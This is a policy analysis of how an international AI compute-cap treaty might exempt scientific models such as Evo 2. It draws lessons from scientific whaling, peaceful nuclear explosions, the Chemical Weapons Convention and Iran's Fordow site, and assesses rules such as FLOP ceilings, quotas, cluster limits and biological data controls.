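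Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. They count anything that makes AI more capable, even as a side effect. This could be awkward for science, because one project could include both work that counts and work that doesn't. Training the final Evo 2 model on DNA would probably not count, but its engineers also developed an architecture that trains faster on long sequences, which could help language models too.

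Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a more detailed definition. They want limits on the work it covers to slow AI progress, and they want the definition to be hard for companies to evade by reframing their work and simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which would exempt most university biology.

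That preference makes sense for a company with a compute budget, because misclassifying a scientific project only uses up part of that budget. Under a treaty, the same mistake could stop a medical model altogether. Exempting a general-purpose model by mistake would also be more serious, since it could allow a training run above the cap.

The methods may not yet be accurate enough for a cap. Dean and Larsen think their basic version would not withstand strong pressure to misreport, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computation, it is accurate enough to confirm that a company has cut its capabilities work by more than two-thirds. But for a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, 6% of a year's computation is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 75 times the Strict Threshold. For a cluster the size of Evo 2's, it is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still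 above the threshold. The 6% is an early estimate, and in a newsletter version of the proposal Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Scientific projects should be easier to classify than a whole AI company's work. A large company runs many different jobs for its researchers and customers, while a genome project's main run uses much the same code and data for weeks. Inspectors could examine that run closely and would have far fewer other jobs to sort. They would lose this advantage if dozens of groups shared a frontier-sized cluster.

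## What happened when earlier treaties exempted science or peaceful uses?

At least one exemption for science has kept a restricted industry ready to restart. Japan hunted whales under research permits for three decades, left the whaling treaty on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, with a fleet it had kept in service throughout. Other treaties put tighter limits on exempt work, with mixed results. The four cases here show what kinds of limits governments have tried, but are too few to show how often exemptions fail.

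| Case | Exempt work | Main limits | Did it keep the restricted capability alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | Killing whales for research | Each government set its own | Yes, for the Antarctic fleet |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Excavation, mining and similar uses | 150 kilotons per explosion, the same as for weapons tests | Hardly, while weapons tests were legal |
| Chemical weapons | Research, medicine and protection | One tonne of the most dangerous chemicals per country | Expertise, but not mass production |
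| Fordow, Iran | Centrifuges for stable isotopes | 1,044 centrifuges, no uranium | Yes, for the site and its machines |

### Scientific whaling

The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits. Article VIII lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales for research, subject to whatever limits on numbers and other conditions the government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The IWC's Scientific Committee reviews proposed permits but can only comment on them. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, and they may sell the meat.

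The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, then gave way under American pressure, and in 1987 it turned its Antarctic fleet into a research fleet. According to *After Withdrawal from the IWC* (Holm, 2019), the government wanted to preserve what was left of the industry so that commercial whaling could restart once the moratorium ended. A new company, Kyodo Senpaku, ran the expeditions. It had 200 employees, three catcher boats and a factory ship, where crews cut up the whales.

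Japan's research hunts were much smaller than its commercial ones, but they kept the fleet's crews and ships in regular use. The IWC's *Total catches* lists 1,941 minke whales for Japan's last commercial season in the Antarctic and 273 for its first research season there, a drop of 86%. The Antarctic research catch peaked at 866 whales in 2005–06. By 2019 Japan had killed 17,637 whales under research permits, about 12,000 of them in the Antarctic.

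Japan's coastal whalers are a rough comparison. The companies that hunted large whales near the coast had no research programme, and they closed in 1987 with government compensation. Small coastal operators survived on species outside the moratorium and, from 2002, on research contracts. Holm found only about 40 of these whalers still working in 2018–19, many past retirement age. A former whaler in the town of Abashiri could not see how the industry would restart without equipment, boats or young recruits. The research permits can't explain the whole difference, because overhunting and weak demand had also hurt the large coastal companies.

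Australia took Japan to court in 2010 over its second Antarctic research programme, JARPA II. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. It declined to judge whether the aims were important or the methods the best available. Some officials could have other motives, as long as the research alone could justify the scale of the whaling. The evidence the court considered included how the researchers had set their target catch, how many whales they actually killed, the timetable and the published results.

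JARPA II counted as scientific research in a broad sense but failed the second part of the test. Its plan called for about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The minke target was roughly double the previous programme's catch, although the two programmes had similar aims. The whalers killed 853 minkes in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and over seven seasons they killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan kept the same targets while maintaining that it could get meaningful results from far fewer whales. The court thought this suggested that the targets had been too high. After killing about 3,600 minkes, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither related to the programme's aims.

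The court also said that Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but could not raise money by killing more whales than the research needed.

This test catches programmes that are too large for their stated purpose, but not programmes of the right size that would still keep a commercial fleet in working order. The judgment also came 27 years after the research hunts began. Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* that it did not affect Japan's North Pacific hunt or rule out future research whaling. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15, then returned with a redesigned programme that took about 335 minkes a season, slightly more than it had taken in most of the early research seasons.

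The convention lets a member leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December 2018, and the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) gives 1 July 2019 as the date commercial whaling would resume. The factory ship Nisshin Maru, which had served in JARPA II, took 223 whales in the first commercial season. Morning Star's *Japanese kill 223 whales in first commercial whaling season for 31 years* named its operator as Kyodo Senpaku, which had run the research hunts.

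The return to commercial whaling did less harm to whales than its opponents might have feared. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and its commercial catch in 2020 was 307 whales, less than half the 640 it had taken under research permits in 2018 and the following Antarctic season. But in 2024 Kyodo Senpaku renewed Japan's whaling capability by launching a new factory ship, the Kangei Maru, which cost 7.5 billion yen (about $49 million), according to ABC News' *Fresh fin whale meat is auctioned for the first time in decades*. The ship could reach the Antarctic, although the company said it would not go there (Takenaka and Bateman, *Japan whaler operator says it has no plan to hunt in Antarctic*).

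### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. A device that can do this can also serve as a bomb, so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any nuclear explosive device, even for peaceful use. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them.

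India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign. Its prime minister had authorised theoretical work on an underground explosion "for peaceful purposes" in November 1964, according to NTI's *India Nuclear Overview*, and on 18 May 1974 India tested a device that it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India took advantage of the fact that the supply agreement did not say whether an explosion could be peaceful. The test did not rely on Article V, which did not bind India and would not have allowed it to build a device.

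India's peaceful programme therefore created a new weapons capability. India did not quickly build an arsenal, though, and waited 24 years before testing again. IDSA's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, from an Indian defence institute, argues that this restraint contradicts the "nuclear fatalism" of the treaty's supporters, who assumed that any country able to make nuclear weapons would do so. The Arms Control Association's *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* is less reassuring, finding that India consistently kept its military options open while pursuing a civilian programme. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can hold a capability in reserve for decades while its neighbours still have to plan for its possible use.

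O'Mahoney (2020) found that the 1974 test also galvanised the treaty's supporters in the United States, and within two years Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had all held out, ratified the treaty. India presumably did not intend this. Abuse of a peaceful-use promise can thus lead governments to tighten the rules, although India kept what it had learned.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Without a limit on peaceful nuclear explosions, either side could have tested a larger weapon and claimed it was for excavation. Their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions therefore set the same limit for each explosion. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a US government paper from that year, says the weapons-test treaty would have been incomplete without the 1976 treaty.

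Engineers sometimes wanted to set off several explosions together, for example to dig a long channel. The treaty allowed groups of up to 1,500 kilotons in total, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, provided that no single explosion exceeded 150. A large group could hide an extra explosion, so checks became stricter as the total rose. A document published by the U.S. State Department explains that observers would confirm the geology and other details, and that for groups of 500 to 1,500 kilotons a local network of seismometers would help to detect a concealed device. The rules even covered depth. The formula in FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* puts a 150-kiloton explosion at least 131 metres below the surface:

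30 × 150^(1/3.4) ≈ 131 metres

The inspection rules were never properly tried. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion, and the Americans had stopped theirs in the 1970s. While it lasted, the exemption probably did little to preserve weapons skills in either country, because both were also legally testing weapons.

That changed when governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s. If exempted, peaceful explosions would have become the only legal way for weapons designers to test a device. China wanted to keep them but gave way in 1996, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. A later conference of its members may consider allowing peaceful ones, but only by consensus and under an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". The treaty has still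 not entered into force.

Negotiators could give up the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions partly because few people still wanted it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* calls Article V effectively obsolete because governments saw less and less practical value in such explosions.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not ban toxic chemicals outright, because industry and medicine use many of them. It permits them for industrial, medical, research, protective and certain other purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This resembles the test in the whaling case, since a government has to justify the amount as well as the purpose, but the convention does not rely on that judgement alone.

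For the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and mustard gas, the treaty also sets fixed limits. A country may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres, and none may be set up for continuous production.

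Other sites have smaller allowances. One additional facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and each approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facility may make the same amount. Members do not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. International inspectors visit the declared facilities. Members may transfer these chemicals only to other members.

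Exempt work preserves some expertise by design, because a country that wants to protect its soldiers from nerve agents needs chemists who understand them. The limits still prevent production on a military scale. Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes when it joined the convention, and it may now hold at most one tonne for permitted purposes. A government that wanted to rebuild such an arsenal would have chemists but no legal factory where they could practise large-scale production.

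The limits are much less useful against small attacks. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. A poisoning takes grams at most, far less than any country may legally hold. The convention's general definition of a chemical weapon already covered Novichoks, but members did not add them to its list of the most dangerous chemicals until 2019, so a treaty that relied only on the list would have missed them.

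### Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The United States and its partners wanted Fordow closed, but Iran refused. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep the site open for science.

Iran could keep 1,044 of its roughly 2,700 centrifuges at Fordow. Of these, 348 would spin without uranium while Iran and Russia converted them to separate stable isotopes, which have uses in medicine and industry. The other 696 would stay installed but idle. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years, and it gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency access as often as every day.

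The number of centrifuges was low enough that they posed little danger by themselves. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A first-generation Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, and making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a common estimate for one bomb, takes about 5,000 units if the plant starts with natural uranium:

5,000 ÷ (1,044 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3 years

But the exempt centrifuges could enrich uranium again as soon as someone fed it to them. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In November 2019 Iran announced that it would resume enrichment at Fordow, and it did so within days. Russia's nuclear industry suspended the isotope project the next month because enrichment and isotope production could not share the same space. Iran was enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow by January 2021 and to 60% by November 2022. Going from 60%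 to the 90% usual for weapons takes little further work. In June 2025 the United States bombed the site.

Inspection at Fordow let the agency report the change quickly, but could not slow it. The idle centrifuges were the weakest part of the arrangement, since they contributed nothing to isotope research and stayed ready for use. Fordow is less useful as evidence about whether exempt work preserves skills, because the deal also allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges at another site, Natanz. Iran's engineers would have stayed in practice without any isotope project.

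### Which limits held

Fixed limits in a treaty worked better than limits the exempt country could set for itself. Japan decided how many whales its scientists needed, and other governments could do little until a court ruled. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can raise its one-tonne limit by claiming its research is important. The convention also has a rule about purpose, which covers chemicals missing from its list, so fixed limits and purpose rules work best together.

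The amount of equipment an exemption preserved mattered more than whether the science was genuine. The court accepted that JARPA II involved research, but the programme also preserved a factory ship and a company to run it. Under the chemical weapons treaty's 100-litre limit on reactors, a protective laboratory can do good research without giving a country the means to fill artillery shells. The whaling treaty had no equivalent limit, such as a rule that research crews use small boats without factory ships.

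Restarting was fastest where equipment stayed assembled. Japan needed a day and Iran a few days, although both had given warning. Outsiders had enough information in both cases, but they lacked time or a response strong enough to change the government's mind. Limits that depend on a wider bargain also last only as long as the bargain does. Fordow's limits lasted less than four years, and the American withdrawal began their collapse.

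Peaceful nuclear explosions were fairly harmless while weapons tests were legal, but under a complete test ban they would have been valuable military practice. An exemption from a compute cap would resemble an exemption from a complete ban, because exempt runs would be the only legal ones above the cap.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Software is easy to copy, so a laboratory that deletes its training code may have kept a copy elsewhere, while a country that scraps its factory ship has to build another. Removing software from an exempt project would therefore give other governments much less assurance than removing centrifuges from Fordow did. Chips are more like ships and centrifuges, because inspectors can count them and a government needs time to replace them.

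Banning exempt work would also delay a restart less in AI than it did in whaling, because AI work is easy to copy. Large coastal whaling faded when it lost its crews and boats, but some of an AI team's capability would survive in public code and papers. The team's unwritten knowledge is the closest parallel to a whaling crew, and Kyodo Senpaku needed only 200 people to keep Japan's Antarctic fleet going.

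The gap between useful science and dangerous capability is also much narrower in AI. One tonne of nerve agent is enough for a country's protective research but is a tiny fraction of a 40,000-tonne military stockpile. Evo 2 used only 44 times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP training run. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in about three and a half years at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, whereas the amount of sarin needed for a battlefield attack does not shrink every year. Restrictions on algorithm research might slow this progress.

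The JARPA II whaling programme produced only two papers, governments lost interest in peaceful explosions, and Iran used isotope work at Fordow mostly to keep the site open. Scientific AI models are already useful, and people rely on them for forecasts and protein research. Their usefulness makes a sham less likely, but it also makes the court's test easier to pass. A large genome-model project could have sensible aims, a suitable number of chips and excellent published results, and still keep a frontier-grade cluster and team ready for a breakout. It would also be harder to close down than JARPA II, because patients, hospitals and drug companies would have good reasons to defend it.

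## How could a treaty limit the exemption?

An exemption could admit a model with broader abilities than its label suggests, keep a large cluster ready for a breakout, or keep engineers in practice. Few treaty rules would address more than one of these risks well, so drafters would probably have to combine several. The ratings below are judgements, which the rest of the section explains.

| Rule | Limits the model's abilities? | Limits the cluster? | Limits engineers' practice? |
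|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of fields | Partly | No | No |
| FLOP ceiling for each run | Yes | No | Partly |
| Yearly quota for each country | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rules on training data | Yes | No | No |
| List of techniques | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limit on cluster size | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on staff | No | No | Partly |
| Approval with an expiry date | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria |

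### A closed list of fields

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves its list of exempt activities open. A treaty could instead name the exempt fields and require an amendment to add another. Among scientific models with published training runs, only protein and genome sequence models have passed 10^24 FLOP, so the list could be very short.

An exemption defined by field would be easy to abuse, because "drug discovery" could cover a general-purpose model that reads chemistry papers. A definition based on inputs and outputs, such as "models that take in and produce only DNA, RNA or protein sequences", would be harder to abuse, but it would delay new kinds of science. For example, biologists who wanted to train a very large model on images of cells would have to wait for governments to amend the treaty. The definition also wouldn't limit the size of exempt models, so a genome model trained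 with 10^27 FLOP would still qualify.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong looked for a better way to draw the line. The comment was about the draft's ban on research, not its training exemption, but both depend on separating narrow work from general work. The commenter offered some deliberately rough ideas in the hope of prompting better ones:

- Researchers must declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions. Predicting text would be too broad.
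- A system is banned if other researchers can copy it into another field and it works well there.
- Developers must show that the system depends on knowledge of its field, by removing that knowledge and measuring the damage.
- A system is banned if a team of testers can get it to do certain forbidden things.

GraphCast would pass the first test easily. Evo 2 is harder to judge because predicting the next letter of DNA is as open-ended a task within biology as predicting text is outside it.

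The copying test is the most relevant to breakout because it measures how easily a team could reuse its work. AlphaFold 2 would probably pass, because its table of amino-acid pairs has no obvious use in a chatbot. Evo 2 and ESM-2 would probably fail, because their developers built them with methods that also work on text. The kind of model that most needs an exemption would therefore not get one. A test based on removing specialist knowledge would give a similar result, since Evo 2 learns from DNA with little biology built in.

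One of the draft's authors replied that they did not have good answers about the details of the research article. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Scher published in June 2026, leaves the question for others. The commenter also worried that a committee under pressure to relax the rules could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. The same could happen with any exemption that relies on officials to decide what counts as science.

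### A ceiling on each exempt run

A ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have allowed all three published biology runs above the Strict Threshold. It would also limit the harm from misclassification, because a general-purpose model exempted by mistake would still have to use slightly less computation than DeepSeek V3 did.

The ceiling would rule out the much larger genome models that existing DNA data could support. Biologists might lose less than the difference in size would imply. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the nonprofit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a study in which broad DNA models predicted gene activity less well than specialised models did, though further training the broad models on that task might close the gap.

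The ceiling would have to count all earlier training of the same model. Better algorithms would weaken it over time. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be worth about 8 × 10^25 of today's FLOP after three years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, suggests that improvement could be much faster. At 60× per year, the same run would be worth 1.8 × 10^26 of today's FLOP after one year.

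The draft's research ban should slow catch-up progress, which means matching abilities that someone has already reached, but a fixed ceiling would probably still have to be lowered over time. The draft lets the director-general change a FLOP threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

A ceiling also doesn't cover inference, the running of a trained model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing rules based on training compute and found that none imposes duties on inference. That gap matters more for misuse than for breakout, where the bigger weakness is that a ceiling doesn't limit the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 21 hours at 40% utilisation, and it would still be available afterwards.

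### A yearly quota

A quota would limit the total computation a country could use for exempt training each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The compute thresholds it lists apply to a single run or to operations per second, and none limits a yearly total.

Suppose each country could use 10^25 FLOP a year. At 40% utilisation, a cluster the size of Evo 2's would need almost five months to use it all:

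10^25 ÷ (2,048 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 12.3 million seconds, or 143 days

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about three days:

10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 253,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

The annual quota would be generous by present standards. It would cover four runs of Evo 2's size, and the three published runs above the Strict Threshold would together use 53% of it. About 800 H100s running all year could use up the quota, while 100,000 could do so in about three days. A government that wanted 100,000 would therefore have to explain what it would use them for during the rest of the year.

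However, a quota wouldn't force the government to give up those chips. It could train a genome model for three days and use the cluster for other permitted work for the rest of the year. If it then left the treaty, it could use the cluster to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

If the quota is measured in FLOP, inspectors have to estimate how fully a laboratory used its chips. At the 14% utilisation that Evo 2 seems to have averaged, 2,048 chips would need 408 days to use up a quota of 10^25 FLOP, so an inspector who assumed 40% would overestimate the laboratory's compute use. Measuring the quota in chip-hours would avoid disputes over utilisation, and at 40% utilisation 10^25 FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours. But a limit on chip-hours would give engineers a reason to get better at getting more out of each chip, which is one of the skills a breakout needs.

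Drafters would also have to decide whether countries could save or share their quotas. Ten countries that pooled a year's allowance could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, as could one country that saved for ten years. Banning both would prevent this but make it harder for scientists in several countries to build a large model together. If 100 countries joined, their combined allowance would still be 10^27 FLOP a year, twice the estimate for Grok 4. A single world quota would keep the total from growing as countries joined, but governments would have to agree on how to divide it.

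### Rules on training data

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives an example of a data rule under which at most 5% of a model's training tokens could be computer code, and the finished model would have to score below some limit on tests of AI research ability. Scher suggests the rule to prevent models that could automate AI research, but a scientific exemption could use a similar one.

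Both parts of the rule have problems. Testers can't yet determine the most a model can do, as Scher acknowledges, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe. The percentage limit also allows more compute as training runs grow. Five percent of a 10^26 FLOP run is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek V3's entire training run.

An absolute limit would work better. A treaty could limit text and code together to 10^22 FLOP of an exempt run. For a model with 40 billion parameters, that allows about 42 billion tokens, which is plenty for species names and short descriptions of genes. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens. The limit would prevent developers from training very large models on both biology and text, but they could still build smaller ones below the compute cap.

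A developer could try to hide text in the scientific data. A sequence of four DNA letters can represent any of 256 characters, so a laboratory could rewrite books as what looks like a genome, and a program that checked only whether the data consisted of DNA letters would accept it. Inspectors could catch this by comparing samples with public databases, since disguised text wouldn't resemble any known organism. That check is weaker for private data, and NTI reports that such data is becoming more important in biology. Scher notes that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research.

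### Lists of techniques

The draft's list of approved techniques could delay science, because a new design would have to wait for approval. Under a less restrictive check described in Scher's later paper, inspectors would review the training code and object to a new method only if it was relevant to frontier AI. A better way to update AlphaFold's amino-acid pairs would pass. Evo 2's architecture would be a difficult case, because it speeds up training on very long inputs, which language model developers also want to process.

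Neither version would stop people from inventing new methods in secret. Scher cites research by Peter Barnett, which found that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas. An exempt scientific cluster would be an obvious choice, and reviewing its code would make it harder to use for secret tests.

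A list could also limit engineers' practice by excluding techniques that frontier developers need. Reinforcement learning is probably the most useful one to exclude. The Evo 2 team did not use it, and a ban on it in runs above the cap would not have affected any of the three largest published biology projects, as far as their developers have reported. Engineers on exempt projects would then still have to learn that stage of training after a breakout, although they could practise it in smaller runs.

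The benefits lost to this ban would grow over time. The experts NTI interviewed think the most transformative development of the next two to five years will probably be biological models that design molecules, test them in an automated laboratory and learn from the results. Depending on how developers train them, the largest of these models might need the excluded technique.

### Limits on cluster size and separate facilities

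Drafters could work out a limit on exempt clusters from the breakout time they want. If they wanted a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least 12 months, the calculation would be:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 8,000 H100s

That is nearly four times the size of Evo 2's cluster. It would even allow the genome model of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP discussed earlier, which would take about three months to train. The limit would have to apply to all of a country's exempt chips together, because otherwise a government could build several clusters and connect them later.

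Algorithmic progress would weaken this rule too. After a year of threefold improvement, 8,000 chips could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in four months. To keep the breakout time at 12 months, the treaty would have to cut the limit to about 2,700 chips after one year and 900 after two. Scientists could still train a model like Evo 2 on 900 chips in about two and a half months, but a few more years of such cuts would make the exemption nearly useless. A size limit therefore depends on how well the treaty's research ban works.

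How well a limit works also depends on the rules for all the other chips. Data centres that run existing models would have far more than 8,000 chips, and a government could use them in a breakout if they had fast enough links. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on the speed or delay of connections. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors restrict the speed and numerical precision of the chips themselves.

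Those measures could fail if developers learn to train models across slow connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may let developers combine even small clusters for large runs. The draft restricts research on such methods and treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are.

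Keeping exempt chips in separate buildings would make these rules easier to enforce. Inspectors would have fewer kinds of work to tell apart, and an operator could cut the power to the whole site from one point. The draft also allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a decision to disable its own cluster. Putting a country's exempt cluster abroad would avoid that problem but would make its scientists depend on another government.

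A government could also build a hidden copy of an exempt cluster, letting engineers practise openly on 8,000 chips while it secretly assembled 8,000 more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors would have to find the hidden chips through sales records, informants or other intelligence.

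### Registration and limits on staff

Only two of the eight proposals include monitoring researchers' employment, and Scher co-wrote both. The simplest version for an exemption would be a register of everyone who works on a run above the cap. If 40 engineers left a genome project in the same month, other governments would know to ask where they had gone. Registration would do little to hinder science, but it would only give warning and wouldn't limit how much practice engineers get at large training runs.

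*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes stronger measures that could apply to exempt laboratories, including full-time auditors, monitoring software on work computers and secure offices without personal devices. The US nuclear regulator set a precedent for such auditors by stationing resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. University scientists would probably dislike the other measures, and some might avoid large projects because of them. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

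A treaty could go further and restrict the staff of exempt projects. Limiting the number of engineers might help slightly. A time limit could easily backfire, because a laboratory that had to replace its engineers every two years would train more people. Excluding former employees of frontier companies would stop them from practising, but it would also remove one of the legal jobs that might keep them out of a secret project.

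Staff limits may matter less as AI improves. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A government could then prepare a breakout run with very few experienced people. Rules for an exempt project would have to cover what its AI systems do as well as whom it employs.

### Case-by-case approval with an expiry date

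Four of the eight proposals require an authority to approve some training runs in advance. A treaty could also make each exemption expire after, say, 12 months, when the laboratory would have to justify its chips, data and staff again.

The effect of review would depend on the questions reviewers have to answer. Under the draft, they would ask whether an activity is safe. The treaty could also require them to estimate how quickly the host government could complete a forbidden run with the exempt cluster and team, so that they consider the risk of breakout in every decision.

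An exemption's expiry date would also have to apply to the hardware. If the exemption ended but the cluster kept its fast links, the chips would still be ready for large training runs, just as the idle centrifuges at Fordow were still ready to enrich uranium. A laboratory that lost its exemption should have to hand over its networking equipment or let inspectors reduce the equipment's speed.

Requiring advance approval would burden scientists mainly with delay and uncertainty. A foundation might hesitate to spend $18 million on a model if the permission could lapse halfway through, so an approval should last at least as long as the planned run. Scher points out that reviews of medical research are slow but that automation could make reviews of AI projects much faster. Registering plans in advance also removes excuses for forbidden work, because either the reviewers misjudged the laboratory's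 plan or the laboratory bypassed them.

Review could be too strict or too lenient. The United States and China might refuse each other's projects out of rivalry, or renewal could become routine once hospitals and drug companies relied on a project. Clear criteria would help with both problems. NTI's experts similarly argue that tests of AI for biological risks can't guide policy until someone has decided which results are unacceptable.

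### Biological misuse as a separate condition

A genome model could satisfy all of these rules and still help someone design a dangerous virus. Controls on viral data do not lengthen breakout time. A treaty should therefore make biological safety a separate condition that a project has to meet as well as these rules.

Most developers of biology models report no safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the 1,196 models it surveyed. Over half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, and only 1.4% of the other models had documented safeguards. Many of these models may pose little risk, and some developers may have used safeguards without describing them.

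Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. When Brixi and colleagues tested whether this had worked, the model predicted the DNA of such viruses poorly, and its scores had no correlation with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned.

But anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the researchers behind it did so with sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting other human viruses and which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 could escape immunity. A compute cap does not protect against this, because training a model of Evo 2's size on a billion more letters would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a small fraction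 of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data instead. They sort biological data into five levels by how much the data might help a model learn dangerous abilities:

| Level | Examples of data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes |
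| 2 | What allows viruses to spread between species or survive in the environment |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity and treatment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones |

Controls would become stricter at each level. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, they could not take its parameters away. Health researchers already use environments like this, but not for large AI training runs, which might need special clusters. A separate exempt facility under the treaty might serve that purpose. However, the draft gives the treaty's technical staff access to all training data, and governments may not want foreign inspectors near the most dangerous material.

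More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling such data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the approach to the handling of sensitive health records and notes that most biological data would stay open. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly.

Their plan covers newly created data, so it can't withdraw what is already public. It also assumes that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for learning dangerous abilities. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and the researchers say they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences.

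Other controls could apply after training. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes different levels of access depending on a tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. A US bill introduced in February 2026 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers. NTI notes that screening for similarity to known threats may miss new sequences designed by AI.

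A treaty might reasonably require developers of an exempt genome model to exclude data above level 0, test the finished model for dangerous abilities and get approval before releasing its parameters. Evo 2's developers met the first requirement voluntarily. The approval requirement would have hindered science more, because the developers released the model, code and data for anyone to use.

### Applying the rules to three models

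The following sets of rules are illustrations and do not come from any treaty draft. Each would apply only to runs above 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would follow the ordinary rules.

- **Set A** allows a run of any size if the model trains on scientific data, with text and code limited to 10^22 FLOP.
- **Set B** adds a national quota of 10^25 FLOP a year, which countries can't save or share.
- **Set C** also limits each country to 8,000 H100-equivalents for exempt training and makes every approval expire after 12 months.

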